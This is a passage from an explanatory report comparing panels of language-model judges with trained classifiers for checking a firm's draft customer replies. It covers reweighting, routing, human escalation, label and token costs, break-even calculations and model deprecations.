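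The models often agreed about the attributes even when they disagreed about the winner. For example, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, but all 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful. Across the whole collection, when two of these models chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Similarly, seven people who compared 21 disputed pairs agreed 57.6% of the time on the winner and 92.8% on the attributes.

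That average leaves out many uncertain judgements, because it counts an attribute only when both models gave the same answer in both orders. It also obscures disagreement in the cases that matter most, since models that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. Some disputes are therefore about priorities, but others are about facts, which new weights can't settle.

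Cao and colleagues adapted each judge by keeping its attribute answers fixed and using logistic regression to fit 87 weights to the labels from each source. With all the training labels, average accuracy rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one of the sources, the gain was 3.99 points instead of 5.49. In that source's pairs, the right answer was always plain and the wrong one elaborate, so a regression could learn to prefer the plain one.

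On JudgeBench, where many pairs have an objectively correct answer, average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.9%, and Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. The method is better suited to learning an organisation's taste than to checking facts, because a strong model's overall verdict can draw on reasoning that a weighted sum of attributes leaves out.

Cao and colleagues also compared reweighting with low-rank fine-tuning on four of the judges:

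| Judge | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | Reweighted, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

With 256 labels from each of the 17 sources, or 4,352 in total, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges. Each set of weights used only the 256 labels from its own source. With all 35,156 training labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges. Fine-tuning can change which features of an answer a model detects as well as how much weight it gives them, but it apparently needs more labels to do so reliably.

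Reweighting a judge with very few labels can make it less accurate. With 32 labels per source, accuracy fell for two of the four judges. With 64, it still fell slightly for one, but rose by 1.1 to 2.2 points for the other three. The firm's 200 labels carry about as much information as 72 evenly split ones, so the firm is near the point where reweighting starts to help.

The firm would need far fewer than 87 questions. Reweighting only the six most influential attributes kept most of the gain for all four judges. It also beat a prompt that listed the same six as criteria for three judges, and was 0.07 points behind for the fourth. But Cao and colleagues used all the training labels to find those six. The firm would have to pick its questions, such as whether a draft promises a refund or a delivery date, from the written policy. It would also have to penalise large weights so that 20 rejections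 don't produce extreme ones.

An earlier study, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, October 2025), tested how much a learned combination of scores improves on a plain average. Ten judges scored 2,000 answers, each judge on one quality such as truthfulness or conciseness. A plain average of the ten scores, converted to the target scale by a fixed rule, explained 49.8% of the variation in the target scores. Refitting that conversion with linear regression raised the figure to 54.4%, and a small neural network that learned how to combine the ten scores reached 57.8%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from correcting the scale of the average, without weighting any judge more than another. The learned methods were also much less affected when the researchers distorted the judges' scales, for example by making the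 scores too generous.

But the target scores all came from a language model rather than from people. The model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and rated the answers as each would. The system therefore learned to predict a model's simulation of human preferences, and the judges may share that model's biases. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose checking against a small set of human ratings.

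In their results, the judge that scored harmlessness was among those that contributed least to the regression's predictions. Harmful answers may have been rare in the data, or the characters may not have cared much about them. Because a regression can give harmlessness little weight even when it matters to the firm, a firm that must never give dangerous advice should enforce that rule with a separate veto.

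### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Routing checks most outputs with a model that takes little compute and calls a stronger one only when the first is likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues used their fine-tuned reward model as the first checker and DeepSeek-R1 as the stronger one.

A comparison can be uncertain because two answers are about equally good, in which case a stronger judge may not help. Or it can be uncertain because the reward model has seen nothing like it. Xu and colleagues measure only the second kind of uncertainty:

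*u* = √(1 + λ × φᵀΣφ)

The list of numbers φ is the reward model's internal representation of the pair of answers. The grid Σ summarises which kinds of pair the training data covered, and λ sets the scale. *u* is close to 1 for pairs similar to the training data and grows as pairs become less similar. If *u* is above a cut-off such as 1.30, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead. Calculating *u* requires a special output layer, which lowered the reward model's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

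The table compares sending the most uncertain pairs with sending the same number at random.

| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench, most uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, most uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 2% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
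| 42–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, making 1,270 of 2,985 possible judge calls gave 86% of the improvement from using the judge every time. On RM-Bench, where the reward model was weaker, making 5,270 of 11,943 calls gave 69%. On RewardBench, time fell less than the number of calls because the uncertain pairs took the judge longer. The 1,270 comparisons took 55% as long as judging every pair.

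The firm can't copy this directly, because the reward model needed 6,766 labelled pairs. But it can route among its judges without any labels. Under a majority rule, the third judge's vote matters only when the first two disagree. In the firm's data, A and B disagree on 16 of 200 drafts, so C needs to check only 8% of drafts. The firm would make about 104,000 calls a month instead of 150,000 and reach the same decisions.

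### Escalating to people with a guaranteed agreement rate

When no model judge is reliable enough, a person can decide. The firm then needs to know how often people would agree with the verdicts it still leaves to the models. *Trust or Escalate* by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) presents model judges that are provably guaranteed to agree with people at a chosen rate. According to Li, the method uses calibrated confidence to decide when to pass a case from a cheap judge to an expensive one.

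Ordinary statistics can provide a guarantee of this type. The firm could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a target, such as staff agreeing with at least 90% of the verdicts that software makes alone.
2. List possible confidence cut-offs from strictest to loosest before looking at the labels.
3. At each cut-off in turn, count how often staff disagree with the confident verdicts, and calculate the highest disagreement rate that is plausible at 95% confidence.
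4. Stop when that rate exceeds 10%, use the last cut-off that passed, and send every less confident case to a person.

Working through the cut-offs in a fixed order matters because, if the firm tried 20 and kept whichever looked best, that one might have passed by luck.

Staff disagreed with four of the 163 drafts that all three judges approved, or 2.5%. The highest plausible disagreement rate is about 5.5%, so these approvals meet a 90% agreement target but not a 95% one. Meeting the 90% target isn't very reassuring, because approving every draft would agree with staff about 90% of the time. The judges also unanimously approve about 40,750 drafts a month, and at a 5.5% error rate, more than 2,200 of those could be bad replies. A firm with few rejections should set a much higher target for approvals or limit the number of bad drafts missed.

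The guarantee also holds only if the labelled drafts are a random sample of the kind of draft the judges will see, and the judges and their prompts stay the same. A new product or a model update can break either condition without any visible sign. Even when both conditions hold, the procedure can approve a cut-off it should have rejected about one time in 20. The promised rate is also an average, so software could be right on 99% of ordinary replies and wrong on every reply about warranties.

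*Conformal prediction*, which Li uses, gives a guarantee that is easy to mistake for this one. For each draft it returns "approve", "reject" or both, and this set contains the human decision at least, say, 90% of the time. A set with both options always contains the human decision, but it leaves a person to decide. If half the drafts get both options, the single answers for the other half could match the human decision only 80% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%.

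### Training a small classifier on the panel's votes

A panel's votes can help train a classifier either as inputs alongside the text, with people supplying the right answers, or as replacements for the human labels. Akasukpe and colleagues tried both on 20,000 pairings of an accounting rule with a passage from a company's accounts. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 11,161 pairings, and people labelled 8,837 of the rest.

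On the disputed cases, a classifier that took the models' votes as inputs did better than a majority vote or any single model. The majority vote had a weighted F1 score of 67.1 and the best single model 71.3. A classifier given only the models' probabilities and agreement patterns reached 72.7. Adding an embedding of the text and tuning the classifier raised this to 81.7. The text apparently helped the classifier learn which kinds of case each model gets wrong. But the classifier trained on about 7,000 human labels at a time, far more than the firm has.

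Using unanimous votes as labels is more tempting because they cost nothing extra. Akasukpe and colleagues trained a search model to find the passages relevant to a rule, using either 4,930 of these votes or 1,616 human labels. They tested it on only 25 rules that were absent from training. The better of two versions found a relevant passage among its top 15 results for 12 rules (48%) when trained on the models' labels and for 8 (32%) when trained on human labels. On rules the search model had already seen, human labels did slightly better. The uncertainty ranges overlapped throughout, so the study shows only that three times as many model labels may be a workable substitute for human labels when training a search model.

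The evidence for classification is less encouraging. When Akasukpe and colleagues added all 11,161 unanimous labels to the classifier's training data, it scored 81.0, no better than the 81.7 it scored without them. Nobody had checked those labels, so the number of wrong ones is unknown.

If the firm trained a classifier on the panel's unanimous votes, the classifier would learn to repeat the panel's mistakes. In a month, the judges would unanimously approve about 1,000 bad drafts. If many of those promise items that are out of stock, hundreds of training examples would label such promises as acceptable. The classifier would get plenty of correct labels for the mistakes the judges already catch, but wrong labels for the ones they miss. It could be faster than the panel, which is sometimes useful, but there is little reason to expect it to be more accurate. The firm would have to test it on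 human labels, because testing it against the panel's own votes would hide the mistakes they share.

### Turning disputed drafts into new labels

Once the panel is running, staff produce labels as part of their normal work when they read the 5,500 drafts it holds for review each month and decide whether each can go out. If the firm records those decisions, it gains about 4,000 labeled rejections a month, a hundred times as many as it started with. These labels could eventually make training a classifier worthwhile.

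They also have the selective labels problem, since staff see only drafts that the judges objected to. In an experiment, Akasukpe and colleagues used human labels from disputed cases to adjust how far a combining method trusted each model's confidence. Adding 100 to 1,000 labels made almost no difference to the method's score of 67.2, but the score fell to 58.2 with 2,000 labels and to 51.3 with 5,000. The labels all came from the hardest cases, so they made a model with fairly reliable confidence look overconfident about everything.

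The firm therefore has to have people read a random sample of the drafts that every judge approved, even though nearly all of them will be fine. Reading 400 a month would take less than seven hours and find about ten bad drafts. From ten in 400, the firm could estimate that between 560 and 1,850 bad drafts a month are getting past all three judges. It couldn't get that estimate from disputed drafts, and the random sample is also the only way to find out that the judges have all started making the same new mistake.

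Checking a sample of the drafts with one rejection would settle whether the firm should read such drafts before sending them, which the original labels left open. If 10 out of 200 were bad, the plausible range for the share of bad drafts would be 2.7% to 9.0%. That whole range is below the 10% at which reading them becomes worthwhile, so the firm could keep sending them unread.

Staff should record whether each draft was held or randomly sampled from the approvals, so that the firm can weight the labels when it estimates an error rate or refits the threshold. A held draft represents only itself, while each of the 400 sampled approvals represents about 102 approved drafts. The firm should also set aside part of the random sample as new test data before using any of it for fitting.

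Disputed cases are often hard for people too. Three accounting analysts independently labelled 161 of the disputed pairings, and pairs of analysts agreed only 65.8% of the time on average. Two specialists then reviewed every case where the analysts disagreed. At the firm, adding a manager's rulings on such cases to the written policy may help more than refitting the weights.

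## What each approach costs to build, run and keep current

Most of the cost of a panel comes from running it on each output, while most of the cost of a classifier comes before it checks anything. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how many outputs an organisation checks before a change in its rules, outputs or suppliers forces it to pay the upfront costs again.

| Cost | Panel of judges | Trained classifier |
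|---|---|---|
| Human labels | A test set | The same test set, plus labels for training |
| Expert time | Writing the policy | Writing instructions for the people who label |
| Set-up | Connecting to the models and recording their votes | Training, comparing several runs and hosting the model |
| Each verdict | One paid call per judge | A small amount of computing |
| Delay | Usually seconds | Usually a fraction of a second |
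| Upkeep | Retesting when the rules or a provider's model change | New labels and retraining when the rules change |

Either checker will also make wrong decisions, and these can cost more than everything in the table.

### The break-even calculation

A classifier pays for itself once its lower running cost has covered the extra cost of building it:

outputs needed = (extra labels + training and set-up) / (panel cost per output − classifier cost per output)

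The test set and the written rules don't appear in the formula because both approaches need them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the example firm would spend $5,000 to build the classifier: $3,000 for 1,000 more labels at $3 each, and $2,000 for set-up. Five judges at 0.4 cents a verdict cost 2 cents a draft, while the classifier costs 0.02 cents. The classifier therefore saves 1.98 cents a draft and breaks even after about 252,500 drafts, or five months.

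A reward model takes eight and a half months to break even against the firm's panel of three judges, and more than two years, or 1.3 million drafts, against a single judge. Nine judges in Kohli's tests were worth only about two independent votes, so a firm that finds its panel expensive should try dropping judges before training a reward model.

The number of labels needed is the least certain figure. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, fine-tuned Laya, an open typed decision model, and compared it with Jev. Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 labels to do no worse than Jev, depending on the subject. No number they tried was enough on LIAR2, a set of political statements to fact-check. If the firm needed 250 to 8,000 labels at $3 each, it would break even after 3 to 26 months.

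### What labels cost

Simple labels are cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of 8.3 cents for each label on a TikTok comment, at a pay rate of £9 an hour. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), having three crowd workers label a text cost £0.41.

Discarding unreliable answers raises the cost of each usable example. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers cost $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers discarded so many answers that 100 usable examples cost $93. Carefully recruited students cost $69 per 100.

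Using expert labelers raises the cost further. *Data Annotation Costs by Country* (Li, 2026) cites a September 2026 job board offering generalists $25 to $50 an hour. Li co-founded a staffing company, so these rates are only a rough guide. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's time at up to $500 an hour, or more than $8 a minute.

If the firm's staff cost $30 an hour, a minute's reading costs 50 cents. The $3 in the example is enough to also pay for a second reader and for a manager to settle disagreements. At 50 cents a label, the firm would break even after two and a half months.

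The $2,000 for set-up may be too low. At $150 an hour, the rate Li gives for software engineers, it pays for about 13 hours of work to train the model several times, test it and put it into service. If the work took 40 hours, break-even would take nine months.

A firm that already runs a panel can save on labels, because staff produce them whenever they read the drafts the panel holds. If those decisions and a random sample of approved drafts supplied all the training data, the only remaining cost of building the reward model would be $2,000 for set-up. The five-judge panel's running costs would exceed that in about two months.

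### What a verdict costs

Providers charge by the token. The table assumes that a judge reads 1,500 tokens (600 of policy, 800 for the customer's message and the draft, and 100 of facts about the business) and writes 300. It uses late-2026 list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI, and the $5,000 classifier from the example.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, read / written | One verdict | Break-even against one judge | Break-even against five |
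|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.03 cents | 50 million drafts (83 years) | 3.8 million (6.4 years) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.6 cents | 862,000 (17 months) | 168,000 (3.4 months) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 2.4 cents | 210,000 (4.2 months) | 42,000 (25 days) |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 3 cents | 168,000 (3.4 months) | 33,000 (20 days) |

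The cheapest judges would cost the firm $15 a month each, so a classifier could save it very little. Five of the most expensive judges would together cost $7,500 a month, and a classifier that performed as well would pay for itself within weeks.

In real judging tests, a verdict cost about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.08 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.41 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev cost about a thirtieth as much as Luna. These figures are based on the totals that Rao and Callison-Burch report for September 2026. The 0.4 cents in the example is therefore realistic for one inexpensive model, Gemini, but ten times too high for another, Luna.

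A judge that reasons at length costs more, because providers charge for the reasoning too. Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost nearly four times as much per verdict if it wrote 2,000 tokens instead of 300.

Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait, and OpenAI also lists half-price rates. At half price, a single Haiku verdict costs 0.015 cents, less than the classifier's 0.02 cents, so the classifier would never break even.

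Putting many items in one prompt saves more when the items are short. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, calculated that putting 25 tweets and all the questions about them into one prompt cuts token costs by over 80%. Six of the eight models they tested stayed within two percentage points of their normal accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt. The firm would save less because its drafts are longer than tweets. Sharing one copy of the policy and the facts among 25 drafts would cut the judge's input tokens by only about 45%.

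Video is far more expensive to check. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), checking a video with a commercial model cost 34% to 51% as much as having a person check it, while a locally hosted model cost 6.8% as much. A gap that large gives an organisation that checks video more reason to run its own model.

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* assumes that a self-hosted model costs $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens to run. At those rates, running the classifier on an 800-token draft costs 0.004 to 0.02 cents. The rates suit hardware that is busy most of the time, but the firm's drafts would occupy a server for only a few hours a month. The firm should therefore rent a server briefly for each batch or use a classifier small enough to run on an office computer.

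*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that fine-tuned BERT-type models cost 10 to 100 times less to run than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and were faster by a similar factor. But the smallest of the four training sets had 25,000 labels, which would cost $75,000 at the firm's $3 per label. The price gap has also narrowed for anyone who can use a small model as the judge, since Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5.

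Delay matters little to the firm as long as replies can wait. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna took 859 seconds to give 5,003 verdicts and DeepSeek took 6,298, with many requests running at once. At those speeds, Luna would check a month of the firm's drafts in 2.4 hours and DeepSeek in 17.5. In a live chat, a few seconds per reply may be too long. OpenAI's safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some launches. OpenAI sometimes runs this slow check in the background and intervenes if it finds something unsafe. That wouldn't work for the firm's email, because the firm can't take back a message after sending it.

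### Falling prices favour judges

The price of small judge models has fallen about tenfold in a year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (October 2025) lists $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, ten times the price of Haiku 5.5. GPT-5.6 Luna launched at $1 and $6, according to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI cut those prices by 80% on 30 July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode*, and GPT-6 Luna now costs half the reduced price or less. OpenAI credits more efficient systems for the July cut, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to competition from cheaper Chinese models.

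Most of a classifier's cost comes at the start, but its savings shrink as judges get cheaper. If the five judges cost $1,000 this month and their price falls steadily by a factor of ten each year, all the firm's future judge calls would cost about $5,200 in total. A classifier that cost $5,000 to build and $10 a month to run would never quite break even.

Prices don't always fall that fast. Anthropic charges $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5, compared with $3 and $15 for Sonnet 4, which is more than a year older. The firm doing the checking also has to switch models to get most of these savings, and retest each time. The price of human labels shows no comparable drop, since most of it pays for people's time.

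Very high volume can still justify training. An organisation that checks 10 million outputs a month would pay $15,000 a month for five of the cheapest judges, or $2,000 for the classifier, so it would recover a $5,000 investment in the classifier in 12 days.

### When the rules change

The classifier breaks even after five months only if the firm's rules stay the same for that long. Suppose they change every four months, and each change means replacing the 1,000 labels and repeating the set-up. In four months, the classifier saves $3,960 compared with the five-judge panel. Rebuilding it costs $5,000, so over each four-month period it costs $1,040 more than the panel.

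That result depends on how much work the firm has to repeat. If it had to replace every label but could retrain for $500, the classifier would break even after about 16 months. A change to one rule may also leave most labels valid. For example, if the refund window goes from 30 days to 60, only drafts about refunds need new labels.

The firm could also have its judges relabel the old training drafts under the new policy. At 2 cents a draft, that would cost $20 instead of $3,000, but the classifier would then learn the judges' mistakes.

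Changing a judge's policy is much cheaper. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), language models helped revise labelling guidelines for biomedical texts, and each round cost between 5 cents and $2 and took 3 to 16 minutes. OpenAI uses this flexibility when it launches a model, often starting with a strict policy and adjusting it as it learns more about the risks.

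The firm still has to check that the new wording works, and some of its test labels will now be wrong. For the refund change, a manager would have to reread the test drafts that mention refunds. The 200 test drafts may include only a few of these, so the firm should also find and label about 50 recent refund drafts, and keep them separate from the random sample. Labeling them at $3 each would cost $150, and running all five judges on all 250 drafts would cost another $5.

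### When the share of bad outputs changes

A better drafting model might cut the share of bad drafts from 10% to 2%. A checker that still catches 75% of bad drafts and holds 5% of good ones would then look much worse to the staff who read the held drafts:

| Share of drafts that are bad | Bad drafts held | Good drafts held | Share of held drafts that are bad | Bad drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
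| 2% | 750 | 2,450 | 23% | 250 |
| 10% | 3,750 | 2,250 | 63% | 1,250 |
| 20% | 7,500 | 2,000 | 79% | 2,500 |

If the share of bad drafts falls from 10% to 2%, staff read more than four drafts for each bad one they find, and they may start approving held drafts without much thought. A rise is easier to miss, because if the share doubles to 20%, more of the held drafts are bad and the checker seems to have improved, while customers receive twice as many bad replies.

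The best threshold depends on the base rate too. In the firm's data, a draft that exactly two of three judges reject has a 33% chance of being bad. If the base rate fell to 2%, that chance would fall to about 8%. Reading a draft is worthwhile only at 10% or above, so the firm should then hold only drafts that all three judges reject. The 33% comes from nine drafts, so the firm should check a larger sample before changing the rule.

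When the base rate changes, software can partly adjust a model's stated probabilities without new labels by estimating the new rate from the model's verdicts. Iqbal and colleagues tried this on Jev with simulated changes. It reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two tasks where Jev's confidence was least reliable. Correcting the probabilities with labelled examples reduced the gap far more.

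A threshold can become unreliable even if the base rate stays the same. Brom and Weigang set a confidence threshold for Jev in English so that at least 95% of accepted answers would be right. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other language and regional settings. A threshold set on clean text could also fail when the text contained ordinary typing mistakes. A firm that starts serving customers in another language therefore needs labels in that language, whichever checker it uses.

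Retraining is not always the best response, so the firm can start by testing its threshold on fresh labels and retrain if no threshold works. Brom and Weigang tested an automatic retraining scheme under changing conditions, and it didn't meet the success criterion they had set in advance. When a change made the model worse, rechecking the threshold every period kept accuracy at the promised level more often.

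With both approaches, the firm has to keep paying for fresh labels. Reading 400 randomly chosen approved drafts a month would cost $200 at $30 an hour, more than the $75 it would pay for five of the cheapest judges.

### When a provider changes or withdraws a model

A firm that uses commercial models as judges can't keep the same panel for long. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the nine judges in Kohli's tests, stopped working on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after its release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised versions, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It is due to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026.

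If each judge lasts about 14 months, a panel of five will lose one roughly every three months. The firm can test a replacement on its existing labels, as long as its rules and drafts haven't changed. Running the new judge on 400 labelled drafts would cost $1.60 at 0.4 cents each. The firm's staff would also have to adapt the prompt, measure which mistakes the new judge shares with the others, and refit any weights or thresholds.

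Smaller changes can also break a checker. Developers often set a model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, to zero so that verdicts vary less. Anthropic removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, and requests that include it now return an error. Valdes Gonzalez warns that a provider's updates can also change a model's behaviour.

Training a classifier avoids these problems only if the firm has its own copy of the model. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers, and existing customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models. A firm that trains a classifier now should start from a model it can download and keep unchanged for as long as it likes. It can also keep a judge unchanged by running an open model on its own or rented hardware.

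### When accuracy is worth paying for

The break-even formula assumes that both checkers make equally costly mistakes. If they don't, the difference can easily outweigh the price of the verdicts.

At $30 an hour, a held draft costs the firm 50 cents to read, and a bad reply that takes ten minutes to put right costs $5. A more accurate checker is worth up to this much extra per draft:

*b* × *c* × ($5 − $0.50) + (1 − *b*) × *f* × $0.50

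Here *b* is the base rate, *c* is the increase in the catch rate and *f* is the reduction in the false rejection rate. The first part subtracts 50 cents because staff still have to read each extra bad draft the checker catches. With a base rate of 10%, improving either rate by one percentage point is worth 0.45 cents a draft, or $225 a month.

On the firm's labelled drafts, a majority vote of three judges caught 80% of bad drafts and held 3.3% of good ones, while each judge alone caught 75% and held 5%. That improvement is worth about 3 cents a draft. The two extra judges would cost 0.8 cents a draft in the running example and 1.2 cents at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price, so they would be worth adding. At Claude Fable 5.2's price they would cost 4.8 cents, which is more than the improvement is worth.

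The same calculation shows when a stronger judge is worth paying for. Replacing Haiku 5.5 with Fable 5.2 costs an extra 2.37 cents a draft. To justify that, Fable would have to catch at least 5.3 percentage points more of the bad drafts without rejecting more good ones. If a bad reply cost the firm $50, perhaps because it had to honour a mistaken refund, half a point more would be enough. If the share of bad drafts fell to 2%, each point on the catch rate would be worth a fifth as much, while avoiding false rejections would be worth slightly more.

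The cheaper classifier saves the firm 1.98 cents a draft compared with the five judges in the example, but that saving would disappear if the share of bad drafts it caught were 4.4 percentage points lower than theirs. Compared with five of the cheapest judges, a gap of 0.3 points would cancel the saving. The firm's test set has only 20 rejected drafts, too few to detect either difference.
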